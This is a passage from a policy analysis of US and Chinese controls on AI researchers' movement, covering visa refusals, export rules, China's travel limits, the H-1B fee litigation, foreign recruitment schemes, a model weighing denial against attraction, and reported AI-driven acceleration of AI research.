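Chinese enrollment had fallen well before Rubio's announcement. It peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon, whose breakdown by field for 2024–25 adds up to about 266,000, a drop of 28 percent. The largest field was mathematics and computer science, which includes AI, with nearly 63,000 students.

Direct refusals under Proclamation 10043 can explain only a small part of that drop. Even at CSET's upper estimate of 5,000 a year, they would have kept out 25,000 students over five years, many of whom would have graduated by 2024. The pandemic, stronger Chinese universities and fear of American officials probably mattered more. Sheehan and Zhuang spoke with Chinese engineers and researchers who described customs officers seizing and searching electronic devices. They also note that daily flights between the two countries were still below 30 percent of their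 pre-pandemic level in late 2025.

The AAU cites federal data showing a 17 percent fall in new international students and a 12 percent fall in graduate students for 2025–26, again for all countries. Cecilia Esterline, an immigration analyst at the Niskanen Center, told the Daily Herald that nobody has determined how much of the decline in visas comes from policy and how much from lower demand.

### Deemed exports

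Export law gives officials some control over what foreign researchers learn after they arrive. When a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this *deemed export* as an export to that person's country. A company that would need a license to send a design to Shanghai would also need one to show it to a Chinese citizen in California. The rules do not apply to permanent residents, and they use a person's most recent citizenship, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

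These rules do not cover most AI work. University scientists rely on an exemption for fundamental research whose results they intend to publish. Private laboratories that keep their methods secret cannot use the exemption, but they rarely need it, because only controlled technology requires a license. The controls cover many chips and the means of making them, but not the general know-how of training a language model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the parameters of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

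Even for chips, controls on people are looser than controls on products. When the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips in 2023, it left deemed exports out of the new license requirements. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company can therefore usually learn how the company trains its models without a license, and the main protection is the company's own access rules. Linwei Ding was allowed under Google's rules to open the files he later copied.

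The American Action Forum argued that Proclamation 10043 might be redundant because export controls and Visas Mantis already protected university research. That argument is weak for AI, since export rules hardly cover the most valuable knowledge. But the proclamation does not fill this gap, because it bars students from entering the country and does not apply to the staff of private laboratories.

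### Evidence of effects

Neither the State Department's statistics nor CSET's study identifies a transfer of technology that Proclamation 10043 prevented. Such evidence would be hard to produce, because a student who never arrives has no chance to pass anything on. Zwetsloot and colleagues took no position on whether the policy works, but they warned that a rule affecting few people can still miss high-risk researchers and block low-risk ones.

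The evidence for checking individuals is better. Chodorow, who opposes the proclamation, writes that he has seen Visas Mantis checks catch scientists who had used cover stories to hide ties to the Chinese military. Immigration law already lets consular officers refuse applicants they have reason to believe are coming to break export laws. Refusals in the State Department's category for espionage, sabotage and technology transfer fell from 586 in fiscal 2020 to 136 in fiscal 2024. Officers may have seen fewer suspicious applicants, put in less effort, or found it easier to cite an applicant's university than to prove intent.

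The refusal statistics also do not show whether rejected applicants went to Singapore or Britain, stayed in China for a doctorate, or gave up research. The Niskanen Center article suggests that some students have probably moved away from sensitive fields on their own, but that precise numbers are impossible without better enrollment data. Simon argues that limits on American training push China to improve its own laboratories sooner. China is keeping a growing share of the AI researchers it trains, which fits that argument but would fit equally well with a strong Chinese job market.

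The refusals may have kept many future workers out of the United States. Among recent Chinese recipients of American science and engineering doctorates, 83 percent were still in the country a few years later. If all 1,964 applicants whom officials refused in fiscal 2021 had earned doctorates and stayed at the same rate, roughly 1,630 would have remained to work in the United States and 330 would have left. The real number of stayers would be lower, because some applicants wanted only a master's degree or a research visit, and some scholarships require recipients to go home for two years. But the policy would have kept out more future returnees than future American workers only if fewer than half would have stayed.

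### China's limits on travel

China has long controlled foreign travel by executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. More recent reports describe limits on staff at private AI companies. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. According to Bloomberg, since early 2026 the Chinese government has required some top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get approval for foreign trips. By September it had told some of them that their families needed permission too. The people affected include well-known startup founders. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives whose work officials consider vital to national security need approval even for short trips.

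Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. It wrote that the limits are not a total ban and that it was unclear whether they cover the families of all the affected specialists.

China's travel limits seem to be partly a response to the sale of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI startup that Meta bought for $2 billion. The Chinese government forced Meta to undo the purchase, and Bloomberg reports that the deal had increased officials' fear of losing both technology and people. Press reports also said that Manus's founders could not leave China while officials reviewed the sale, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the deal's cancellation. Deutsche Welle describes the government's wider aim as keeping both money and talented people inside key industries.

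The clearest confirmed measure is a set of exit and entry rules that the State Council published in July 2026 and that took effect on September 15. According to the state-run China Daily, as quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), officials can stop a person from leaving if they suspect that person of breaking export or technology trade rules and think the breach could endanger China's industries or technology. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) links the rules to a technology race in which each country accuses the other of stealing AI capabilities. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the Chinese government was targeting executives and engineers of technology companies, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign firms, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce the rules.

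The published rules cover people suspected of an offense, so they do not confirm the reports about Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg describes an approval system that applies to people because of their jobs, under which an engineer who has broken no rule could still need permission to attend a conference.

### Two kinds of control

Proclamation 10043 affects visa applicants in their twenties, most of whom don't yet know any secrets, and the American professors who wanted to hire them. China's travel limits affect people who have already succeeded, along with their families. They also make it harder for companies to do business abroad, since a founder may need an official's permission to meet a foreign investor or customer.

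China's travel limits are easier to enforce than American visa bars. China already controls who leaves the country as well as who enters, and the people it worries about work for a few known companies. DeepSeek's V4 paper, for example, lists fewer than 300 research and engineering staff. American visa officers have to judge about 19,000 new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering each year, with little information about what any of them will be doing in ten years.

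Knowledge still spreads despite both countries' restrictions. A student whom the United States refuses can learn much the same material elsewhere or from published papers, and graduates of universities outside the unpublished list can enter. China cannot recall researchers who have already settled abroad, and its AI companies share much of their knowledge by releasing open-weight models and detailed papers. A travel ban mainly protects what those papers leave out, such as failed training runs and plans for the next model.

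China limits AI specialists' travel to avoid losing them, while the United States bars visa applicants it sees as risks. Both policies can put off people whom the government wants. Bloomberg notes that ambitious Chinese specialists may now have to choose between a career at home and leaving early, before they are important enough for officials to restrict. If a Chinese engineer at Google or OpenAI returns for a senior post at a Chinese AI company, the engineer, and perhaps a spouse and children, may now lose the freedom to leave again. That risk makes offers from Chinese recruiters less attractive.

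## The $100,000 H-1B fee and rival offers to researchers

Foreign researchers who pass the American security checks still need permission to work. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has tried to charge employers about $100,000 for an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers. Meanwhile, several other governments have offered money and faster visas to researchers who might otherwise have chosen the United States.

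### How foreign researchers get permission to work

Foreign students who finish an American degree can usually work for a year on their student status, and for two more years if the degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Many then move to an H-1B visa, which an employer requests and which normally lasts up to six years. Congress caps new H-1Bs for companies at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Companies ask for far more, so the government holds a lottery. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the cap and can hire at any time.

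The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no cap or lottery, but applicants have to document awards, influential papers or similar achievements. It suits a well-cited scientist better than a gifted engineer who has published little. A green card gives permanent residence, but Congress limits each country's share, so Indian and Chinese applicants can wait for years and often rely on an H-1B in the meantime.

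### Who had to pay the fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation barring new H-1B workers from entering the country for a year unless their employer paid $100,000. Employers had typically paid about $2,000 to $5,000 for the visa, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026).

A month later, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) narrowed the fee to workers who were outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa. Students already in the country could switch to an H-1B without paying it. A Chinese doctoral graduate of Stanford joining OpenAI was therefore exempt, while a French engineer hired from Paris was not. Envoy Global's *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), a guide from an immigration services company, explains that the fee did not apply to O-1 visas. The government could waive the fee in the national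 interest, but USCIS said waivers would be "extraordinarily rare" and would require, among other things, that no American could do the job.

The government told a court that only 85 employers had paid the fee by February 15, 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. Companies still had no trouble filling the quota. Miano (2026), in *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, reports that 54 percent of H-1B recipients in 2024 were already in the United States. If the same share held for the previous year's 343,981 lottery entries, about 186,000 candidates would have been exempt from the fee, more than twice the number of visas. On this reasoning, the fee changed who received visas more than how many the government issued, and it favored people who had studied in America over people trained abroad.

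Lottery entries fell by 38 percent, to 211,600. The fee was probably one cause, but the government changed the lottery at the same time. The law firm Fragomen explains that a candidate offered the highest of four wage levels now gets four entries and a candidate at the lowest level gets one. This gave companies less reason to enter low-paid candidates and improved the odds for the well-paid engineers AI companies want.

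The $100,000 fee, a thousandth of a $100 million pay package, did not stop fast-growing AI companies from sponsoring foreign staff. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, compared certified H-1B applications in the first quarter of 2026 with those a year earlier. OpenAI's more than tripled, Anthropic's rose from roughly 10 to nearly 60, and Nvidia's rose 19 percent to about 765, while Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's fell steeply. The counts include transfers and promotions, which owed no fee, so the AI companies did not necessarily pay $100,000 for each person.

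### The courts and the second fee

Three groups of plaintiffs sued over the fee, and the judges disagreed. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it, citing the president's broad power to restrict foreigners' entry, according to Lawfare. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in March 2026. In June, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can impose. A different appeals court refused to suspend his ruling on July 24, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Four days later USCIS agreed to stop collecting the fee, but the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay* (2026) notes that the government still planned to collect it if it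 won.

Trump extended the proclamation for another year on September 18, 2026. Less than two weeks later, a California judge ruled that agencies had put the fee into effect without following the required procedure. The government has suspended the fee while the litigation continues, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

The administration has also proposed a different fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking. It would apply to every H-1B petition that counts against the annual cap, whether the worker is in the United States or abroad. Xinhua (2026) reports that the government expects the fee to raise $8.8 billion a year, which assumes that companies would still buy all 85,000 visas at that price.

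| | Proclamation fee | Proposed fee |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Company hires a researcher from abroad | Pays | Pays |
| Company hires a foreign graduate in the US | Exempt | Pays |
| University hires a researcher from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| Status in late 2026 | Suspended, under appeal | Proposed |

The second fee would matter much more for AI because foreign graduates of American universities are the main source of new researchers. It would be a small cost for Anthropic but a large one for a ten-person startup, which might have to pay it when an engineer's student work permission ran out. Brown University (2026) warned its international students that the proposal would affect recent graduates looking for company sponsors. These graduates could still try for an O-1 visa, or take a university job, where the fee would not apply.

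Immigration agencies are allowed to charge enough to recover the full cost of their services. In *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security argues that these costs include work by the Justice, State and Labor departments. AIP calls this a novel reading of the law and expects lawsuits. If the courts revived the first fee and the new fee also took effect, a company hiring from abroad could owe both, because the department says the new fee would be added to all others.

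### The case for a fee

The proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), is based mainly on complaints about outsourcing companies, which supply other firms with computer staff. Information technology workers' share of the H-1B program rose from 32 percent in fiscal 2003 to an average of more than 65 percent in the last five years. Trump cited a study that found entry-level H-1B workers cost employers 36 percent less than regular staff, and described Americans who had to train their own replacements. One software company was approved for more than 5,000 H-1B workers around the time it announced more than 15,000 layoffs.

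A flat fee is a crude but logical way to discourage employers from using the visa for cheap labor. Spread over a three-year visa, $100,000 comes to about 42 percent of salary for a programmer who earns $80,000, but only about 7 percent for a researcher who earns $500,000. The fee would drive out employers who use the visa to save on wages and keep those who badly need a particular person. A lottery cannot distinguish between them, so an outsourcing company with thousands of entries can crowd out a laboratory that wants one specialist.

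Opponents reply that a fee also excludes employers who need a specialist but have little money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Statement on H-1B Decision* (2025) says small and medium-sized businesses can least afford it. The proclamation fee also missed much of the abuse it was meant to stop, since an outsourcing company could hire someone already in the country without paying it. The weighted lottery is better targeted because it favors high salaries without charging employers extra.

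The proclamation's strongest wage evidence is a 2017 study by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the US*. Trump quoted its estimate that, without foreign workers, American computer scientists' wages would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher in 2001 and their employment 6.1 to 10.8 percent higher. He left out that, in the same economic model, immigration raised the output of information technology goods by 1.9 to 2.5 percent, lowered prices and made Americans as a whole better off. The study therefore supports the claim that immigration hurts some computer scientists, but not that it hurts the country overall.

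### What happened when the United States restricted visas before

Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) uses government data on multinational companies' foreign subsidiaries to study how companies respond to a shortage of H-1B visas. It first compares companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with others that had not, after the annual cap fell from 195,000 visas to 65,000 in fiscal 2004. It then compares similar companies that won or lost by chance in the later visa lotteries. In both comparisons, companies short of visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China, and the effect was strongest for research-intensive firms.

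For each visa refused, the average multinational added an estimated 0.4 jobs overseas, and the most international companies added about 0.9. Refusing visas therefore moved much of the work abroad instead of keeping it for Americans. Some of it went to China, where local engineers could learn from American employers even though Washington wanted to limit China's access to technology.

Other lottery studies disagree about what happens inside the United States. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) matched the fiscal 2006 and 2007 lotteries to tax and patent records. They found that winning an extra visa did not measurably increase a company's patents, and that the new worker mostly replaced someone else the company would have employed. They also found some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits, as critics of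 the program would predict.

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Parag Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) uses census records that link workers to employers to study the first large lottery, in 2007. Companies that won grew more and were more likely to survive, and on balance they did not replace American graduates. The gains were larger for small and highly productive firms. Doran and colleagues studied lotteries that covered only petitions arriving as the cap was running out, so the companies may have been less typical. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner, 2022) covers only startups. Those that won a larger share of the visas they requested were more likely to raise further money and to be bought or listed on the stock market, and they later received more patents.

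The studies are consistent if the value of a visa depends on the employer. A company that wants a cheaper programmer saves on wages, while a young company that cannot find a specialist may gain enough to survive. Leading AI companies and AI startups are more like the second kind, but the evidence comes from the 2000s, and none of it covers AI researchers separately.

Immigrants founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 American companies (65 percent) on a 2023 Forbes list of promising AI firms, according to *AI and Immigrants*, a report by the National Foundation for American Policy, a think tank that favors skilled immigration. Eighteen of the 43 had a founder who first came to the United States as an international student. We can't tell from this list how many of the companies would have existed without their immigrant founders, since native-born partners might have started some of them anyway.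 But many of the founders had no company or fame when they came to study, so a system that admits only people who are already accomplished would have missed them.

### What other governments offer

Several governments have treated American policy as a chance to recruit scientists, as China has with its K visa for young scientists. Many of the offers came after the Trump administration cut research grants in 2025, so they targeted academic scientists in general.

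| Government | Announced money | Target |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Global Talent Fund | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 researchers, including team members |
| European Union, Choose Europe | €500 million, 2025 to 2027 | No headcount |
| Canada, 2025 budget | C$1.7 billion over 13 years | More than 1,000 researchers |
| South Korea, Brain to Korea | Visas and benefits more than large grants | 2,000 researchers by 2030 |
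| United Arab Emirates | University posts, scholarships, ten-year visas | No headcount |

Britain set up its Global Talent Taskforce in June 2025 to attract leading scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. An accompanying fund pays relocation and research costs. The government divided it among 12 universities and research institutes, which choose the recruits. The budget comes to £675,000 to £900,000 per recruit over five years, including laboratory costs. Recruits still needed a visa, and in 2025 a five-year Global Talent visa cost about £6,000, mostly for a health surcharge payable in advance. Each family member needed one too.

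The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched the €500 million Choose Europe plan in Paris in May 2025. Part of the plan raises the extra start-up money that the European Research Council can add to a grant when a scientist moves to Europe from €1 million to €2 million. If the whole €500 million went to these supplements, it would pay for 250 scientists across all fields.

The first results in Europe came from Aix-Marseille University in France, which had already opened a €15 million program called Safe Place for Science in March 2025. It received 298 applications for about 20 places and introduced its first eight American recruits that June. The response shows that a modest sum can attract scientists when their own funding is in danger, much as George Soros's grants kept Soviet researchers in science. But the program was mainly for fields under political pressure, such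 as climate research and health, and AI researchers were not short of American money.

Canada's plan is the largest. Most of it, C$1 billion, pays for research chairs at universities, and another C$133.6 million is for 600 doctoral students and 400 postdoctoral researchers who move to the country. The budget also promised a faster route for H-1B holders. Canada had made them a similar offer in July 2023, when it opened 10,000 open work permits to H-1B holders and filled the quota within two days. The offer was easy to accept for people already on the continent, many of them waiting for green cards. The speed is good evidence of demand, but an approved permit is weaker evidence of a move, since holders could keep it as a backup while staying in the United States.

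South Korea has to keep its own researchers from leaving as well as attract new ones. In 2025 the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that the country had lost a net 0.36 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn users in 2024, one of the worst results in the OECD. The government responded with the K-Tech Pass, which offers engineers in advanced industries a special visa and tax relief and aims to bring in 1,000 people by 2030. The science ministry's separate Brain to Korea plan aims to recruit 2,000. South Korea could meet both targets and still lose more specialists than it gains.

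The Gulf states have focused on AI for longer. Abu Dhabi opened the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019, offered its students full scholarships, and hired Eric Xing, a prominent machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, as president. The emirate's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon, an open-weight language model that led a widely used public ranking of open models for a time in 2023. These institutions can offer research budgets, computing power and untaxed salaries together, whereas a British or Canadian grant mostly pays for a university post.

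Some Saudi recruitment gained little more than the use of researchers' names. Science magazine reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University was offering highly cited foreign professors about $72,000 a year for part-time posts that required them to spend a few weeks on campus and list the university as an affiliation. The professors kept their jobs abroad, as many Thousand Talents recruits did, and their citations raised the university's standing even though their laboratories stayed where they were.

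### Have these offers moved frontier AI researchers?

The United Arab Emirates has the best claim to have attracted AI talent through a state program. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used LinkedIn data to estimate that the country had a net gain of about 4 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn users in 2024, among the highest rates in the world. But LinkedIn counts anyone who lists AI skills, so the gain includes consultants and software staff who would never train a large model. Low taxes and a booming economy would also have attracted some of them without a state program. Xing and the university's faculty are clearer cases of state recruitment because a state institution created their jobs. Recruits in the Gulf built Falcon, a strong open-weight model, though it was not the most capable model of its time.

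Canada provides a rare named example of a state program recruiting a scientist who works with AI. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist who uses machine learning to design molecules, left Harvard for the University of Toronto in 2018 to take a Canada 150 Research Chair. The chairs were part of an earlier C$117.6 million program that recruited about two dozen people. Aspuru-Guzik has said he started thinking about leaving after the 2016 US election. The chair probably influenced where he went more than whether he left, so it contributed much to Canada's gain but little to the American loss. He was also a professor applying AI to science, and had not trained frontier models for a company.

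The British, European and Korean targets are too small and too broad to affect the frontier much unless AI researchers make up an unusually large share of the recruits. If a tenth of Britain's 80 places went to AI researchers, the country would gain eight people, some of them junior team members. That could still matter a great deal to one laboratory. But Britain's main attraction for frontier researchers is probably Google DeepMind and the American companies with London offices, which can pay far more than the fund.

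International counts do not show a shift toward these countries. According to Carnegie China, the share of NeurIPS authors working outside both the United States and China fell from 30 percent in 2019 to 25 percent in 2025. But researchers wrote the 2025 papers before most of the new schemes had paid anyone, so the fall is better evidence of China's growth than of whether the offers work.

Several of these programs score their applicants, so an evaluator could compare AI researchers just above and just below a cutoff, as Ganguli did for Soros's grants. The evaluator could then count how many in each group had moved two years later. Canada's plan to fund 1,000 students and postdocs would suit this kind of study, since early-career researchers are numerous and rarely get nine-figure offers.

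## Denial and attraction compared

People who want to keep Chinese researchers out of American laboratories and people who want to recruit more of them both expect some researchers to take valuable knowledge home, and both acknowledge that theft happens. They disagree about whether those losses outweigh the work of the researchers who stay, and about whether to judge a policy only by what China gains or by its effects on both countries.

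### The case for each policy

The House select committee on China makes the main political case for denial. Its report on Chinese graduate students argued that visa policy still lets Chinese defense organizations use American universities. The committee's September 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, accused the Pentagon's research office of failing to protect taxpayer-funded defense research. Simon cites that report as an example of how the debate treats American universities as accidental training grounds for a competitor.

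Security analysts also point to China's institutions. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence official, said that scientific collaboration has to rest on transparency and reciprocity, and that China always works in its own interests. According to the workshop summary, Chinese universities, companies and courts act differently from their American counterparts because the state plays a different role. This is a serious answer to the point that most Chinese researchers are honest, since an honest researcher who returns to China may still have an employer that cannot refuse an official's request.

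Puglisi also rejected the claim that the United States needs China's help with problems such as climate change and weapons proliferation. Simon's case for attraction does not depend on that claim, because it concerns people who move to the United States. He argues that America's advantage is a "capture effect," in which it attracts strong foreign students, keeps many through their most productive years and turns their work into American research and companies. He puts the number of college-educated workers of Chinese origin in the United States at more than 750,000, mostly in technical jobs. Even those who go home have usually worked in American laboratories for years first.

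Simon adds that if students are kept out, the government would have to pay for the graduate labor and laboratory staff that they now supply. He finds little evidence that it is doing so on a large scale. He also warns that when joint work stops, research in China moves into more closed settings and is more likely to surprise Americans. Supporters of denial can reply that joint work shows Americans only what Chinese institutions choose to share, which is why Puglisi asks for reciprocity.

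The Quincy Institute, which published Simon's brief, points out that political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitant to commit fully to China. On this view, broad American barriers would give up an advantage that China cannot easily copy. In November 2026, Brookings published *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, in which experts on both sides debated the question.

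Scholars at the Hoover Institution and Carnegie also favor attraction, for reasons specific to AI. Zegart and Johnston say in a Stanford HAI brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), that export controls and spending on computing are not enough to meet the challenge from China's researchers. They call for new investment in attracting talent and in American technical education. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend a similar mix, plus research grants and more certainty about visas.

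The Hoover Institution update on DeepSeek says that American institutions train researchers who leave, and a supporter of denial could instead conclude that those institutions should stop training them. Whether that makes sense depends on how many leave, which a study of one Chinese company's staff cannot show.

### One hundred researchers

Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers found that after six years, 87 were still in the United States and ten were in China. The unit for comparing admission with refusal is the output of an ordinary researcher from this group.

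Nobody knows what these people would have done if the United States had refused them all. If 70 had worked on AI in China at half the productivity, and the other 30 had left the field or gone to a third country, China would have gained 70 × 0.5 = 35 units.

If the United States admits all 100, China gets the work of the ten who return, plus any extra knowledge they bring. If each returnee's extra knowledge is worth *k* times an ordinary researcher's output, China's gain is 10 × (1 + *k*). Refusal reduces China's gain only if that total exceeds 35, which requires *k* to be greater than 2.5.

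That test leaves out U.S. losses. If a unit the United States loses matters as much as a unit China gains, refusal must also offset the 87 units lost. The condition becomes 10 × (1 + *k*) > 35 + 87, so *k* must exceed about 11.

In general, refusal is the better policy when *k* > (*A* + *wS*) / *R* − 1. Here *A* is the refused group's output in China, *S* is the number who would have stayed in the United States, *R* is the number who would have gone to China, and *w* is the weight given to American output relative to Chinese output. If *w* is a quarter, *k* must exceed 4.7. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about *w*, which studies of researchers cannot determine.

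| Assumptions | Stay in US | Go to China | Output in China if refused | *k* needed, counting only China | *k* needed, counting both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 87 | 10 | 35 | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| Refused group does worse (40 people at half output) | 87 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Refused group does better (85 people at 80 percent) | 87 | 10 | 68 | 5.8 | 14.5 |
| More go home | 70 | 27 | 35 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
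| Nearly half go home | 50 | 47 | 35 | None | 0.8 |

The productivity figure of one half is a guess, and DeepSeek's largely homegrown staff suggest that it may be too low for China's best graduates. A higher figure would make refusal less effective. On the other hand, everyone in the sample had already published at a leading conference, and some might never have reached that level without American training.

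The calculation also assumes that no one replaces the 87, although universities and companies would fill some of their positions. If all 87 had replacements who were half as productive, the American loss would fall to 43.5 units and the figure in the last column of the starting case would fall to about 6.9. Studies of H-1B lotteries have reached different conclusions about how easily companies find such replacements.

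### What could reverse the result

One exceptional returnee could matter more than the other nine together, which an average hides. Suppose nine bring no extra knowledge and contribute one unit each, while the tenth contributes *x* units. Counting only China, refusal is worthwhile if 9 + *x* is greater than 35, that is, if *x* exceeds 26. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, may well have contributed more than that.

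But if Yang had been refused a visa, he would still have been a gifted Tsinghua graduate. If he had then worked in China at half his actual output, refusal would have been worthwhile only if he was worth more than 51 ordinary researchers, or 225 counting both countries. Refusing everyone would also have lost the exceptional people among the 87, whom no visa officer could have told apart from Yang when they were students. Still, the returnees seem to have been an unusually strong group, so ignoring exceptional people would make the case for denial look weaker than it is.

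The strongest argument for denial is the risk of theft by people who stay, because the number of returnees does not limit that theft. If the ten returnees bring nothing extra, one thief among the 87 who stay would have to pass on something worth more than 25 units for refusal to be worthwhile on the China-only test, or 112 units if both countries count. Samsung's memory recipe, which cost 1.6 trillion won to develop, would probably exceed both thresholds. But Korean engineers took it from a Korean company, so no visa rule could have stopped them.

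How often foreign researchers steal is hard to measure. Simon cites MIT Technology Review's finding that only 19 of 77 China Initiative cases included charges of economic espionage or intellectual property theft. Such counts omit undetected thefts, and even rare thefts can be very damaging.

A falling stay rate would change the result most directly. With the other assumptions unchanged, refusal would reduce China's gain, even without any extra knowledge, once more than 35 of the 100 went to China. Counting both countries, the result would change only if fewer than 31 stayed in the United States. American stay rates are far higher than that. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports a steep rise in scientists returning to China, but the number of returnees can rise without a fall in the stay rate if more people have gone abroad.

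Denial policy can lower the stay rate, as the faster departures after the China Initiative began suggest. It can also make those who remain less productive. At a Hoover Institution panel, the MIT economist Yasheng Huang said that the law enforcement approach had reduced the productivity of US-based scientists by up to 11 percent. An 11 percent loss among the 87 who stayed would be 9.6 units, almost as much as the ordinary work of the ten who left. Huang's figure does not come from AI companies, where staff depend less on federal grants and may have less reason to fear investigators.

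### Narrower options

Governments and laboratories have options between admitting everyone on equal terms and refusing everyone, such as screening people by what they will work on. Simon wants officials to assess the project and the technology, and to treat nationality as only one factor in the risk. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes sorting collaborations into risk categories, the highest of which would rule a project out on security grounds. Professional societies, subject experts, research security officers and government liaisons would agree on the categories, so that universities no longer had to interpret vague federal advisories.

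The scheme would let scientists who benefit from a collaboration help judge its risk, which is a weakness. Another is that it covers research partnerships, while companies do most frontier AI work. But a company can apply the same idea to its own jobs, and its mistakes would do much less harm than wrongly refusing visas. If it wrongly kept ten of the 87 away from its most sensitive files, and each was a fifth less productive in another role, the United States would lose the equivalent of two people's output instead of 87.

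Security inside laboratories protects against thieves of any nationality, including citizens and people who never return to their home countries. AI companies already know that some of their information is worth protecting. In November 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up work at the company. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A company can also restrict access to such evidence internally, but it cannot do the same with an engineer's judgment. Access controls would therefore reduce theft by the 87 more than the loss of knowledge that leaves with the ten.

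Disclosure rules help an employer find conflicts of interest, but they are weak against deliberate theft. The American rules on malign talent programs cover people with federal research grants, and a private laboratory could write similar duties into its employment contracts. These duties work only if employees tell the truth, and they would not have stopped Linwei Ding in time, because he applied to a talent plan after he had copied most of the files he took from Google. Simon supports strict enforcement of disclosure as long as the government pays for the staff and training it requires. Without that funding, he expects universities to turn down harmless collaborations to avoid trouble.

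Faster permanent residence could reduce the number of people who leave. Suppose it persuaded five of the ten returnees to stay, and that each returnee brings home 2.5 units of extra knowledge, the point at which refusal makes no difference to China. China's gain would fall from 35 units to 17.5, and the United States would have 92 researchers instead of 87. Under these assumptions, attraction would also deny China more knowledge than refusal would.

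Nobody has shown that a green card would have such a large effect. Many of the returnees took professorships or senior posts in China, and a green card would not have given them equivalent jobs in America. It might do more for founders, because an H-1B ties a worker to an employer. Simon recommends clearer routes to residence for science graduates and visas that suit entrepreneurs.

Permanent residence also exempts foreign workers from the deemed export rules but subjects them to the 2022 limits on work for advanced Chinese chip plants. A government that speeds up residence for chip engineers would therefore have to rely more on checks before approval and on employers' own access rules.

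### How AI-assisted research changes the value of people

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that laboratories rarely share such data, though researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A researcher who has seen unpublished figures like these inside a company takes home knowledge that outsiders lack, which makes the researcher worth more to a rival and raises *k*. Publishing the figures lowers *k* again, because a rival no longer needs a recruit to learn them.

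METR researchers found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Their estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they analyze the benchmarks, and the estimate is 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

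The effect on each researcher must be larger than the effect on overall progress, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), because a model's capability depends on both computing power and methods. Suppose methods account for two-thirds of normal progress and growth in computing power for one-third. If total progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

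Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need both chips and researchers' time. If the two inputs matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must speed up by the square of the gain in methods, or about six times in this example. Cotra's range is four to nine. She raises it to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as progress continues, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. These figures are very uncertain. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the first two steps give a speedup of about 2.6.

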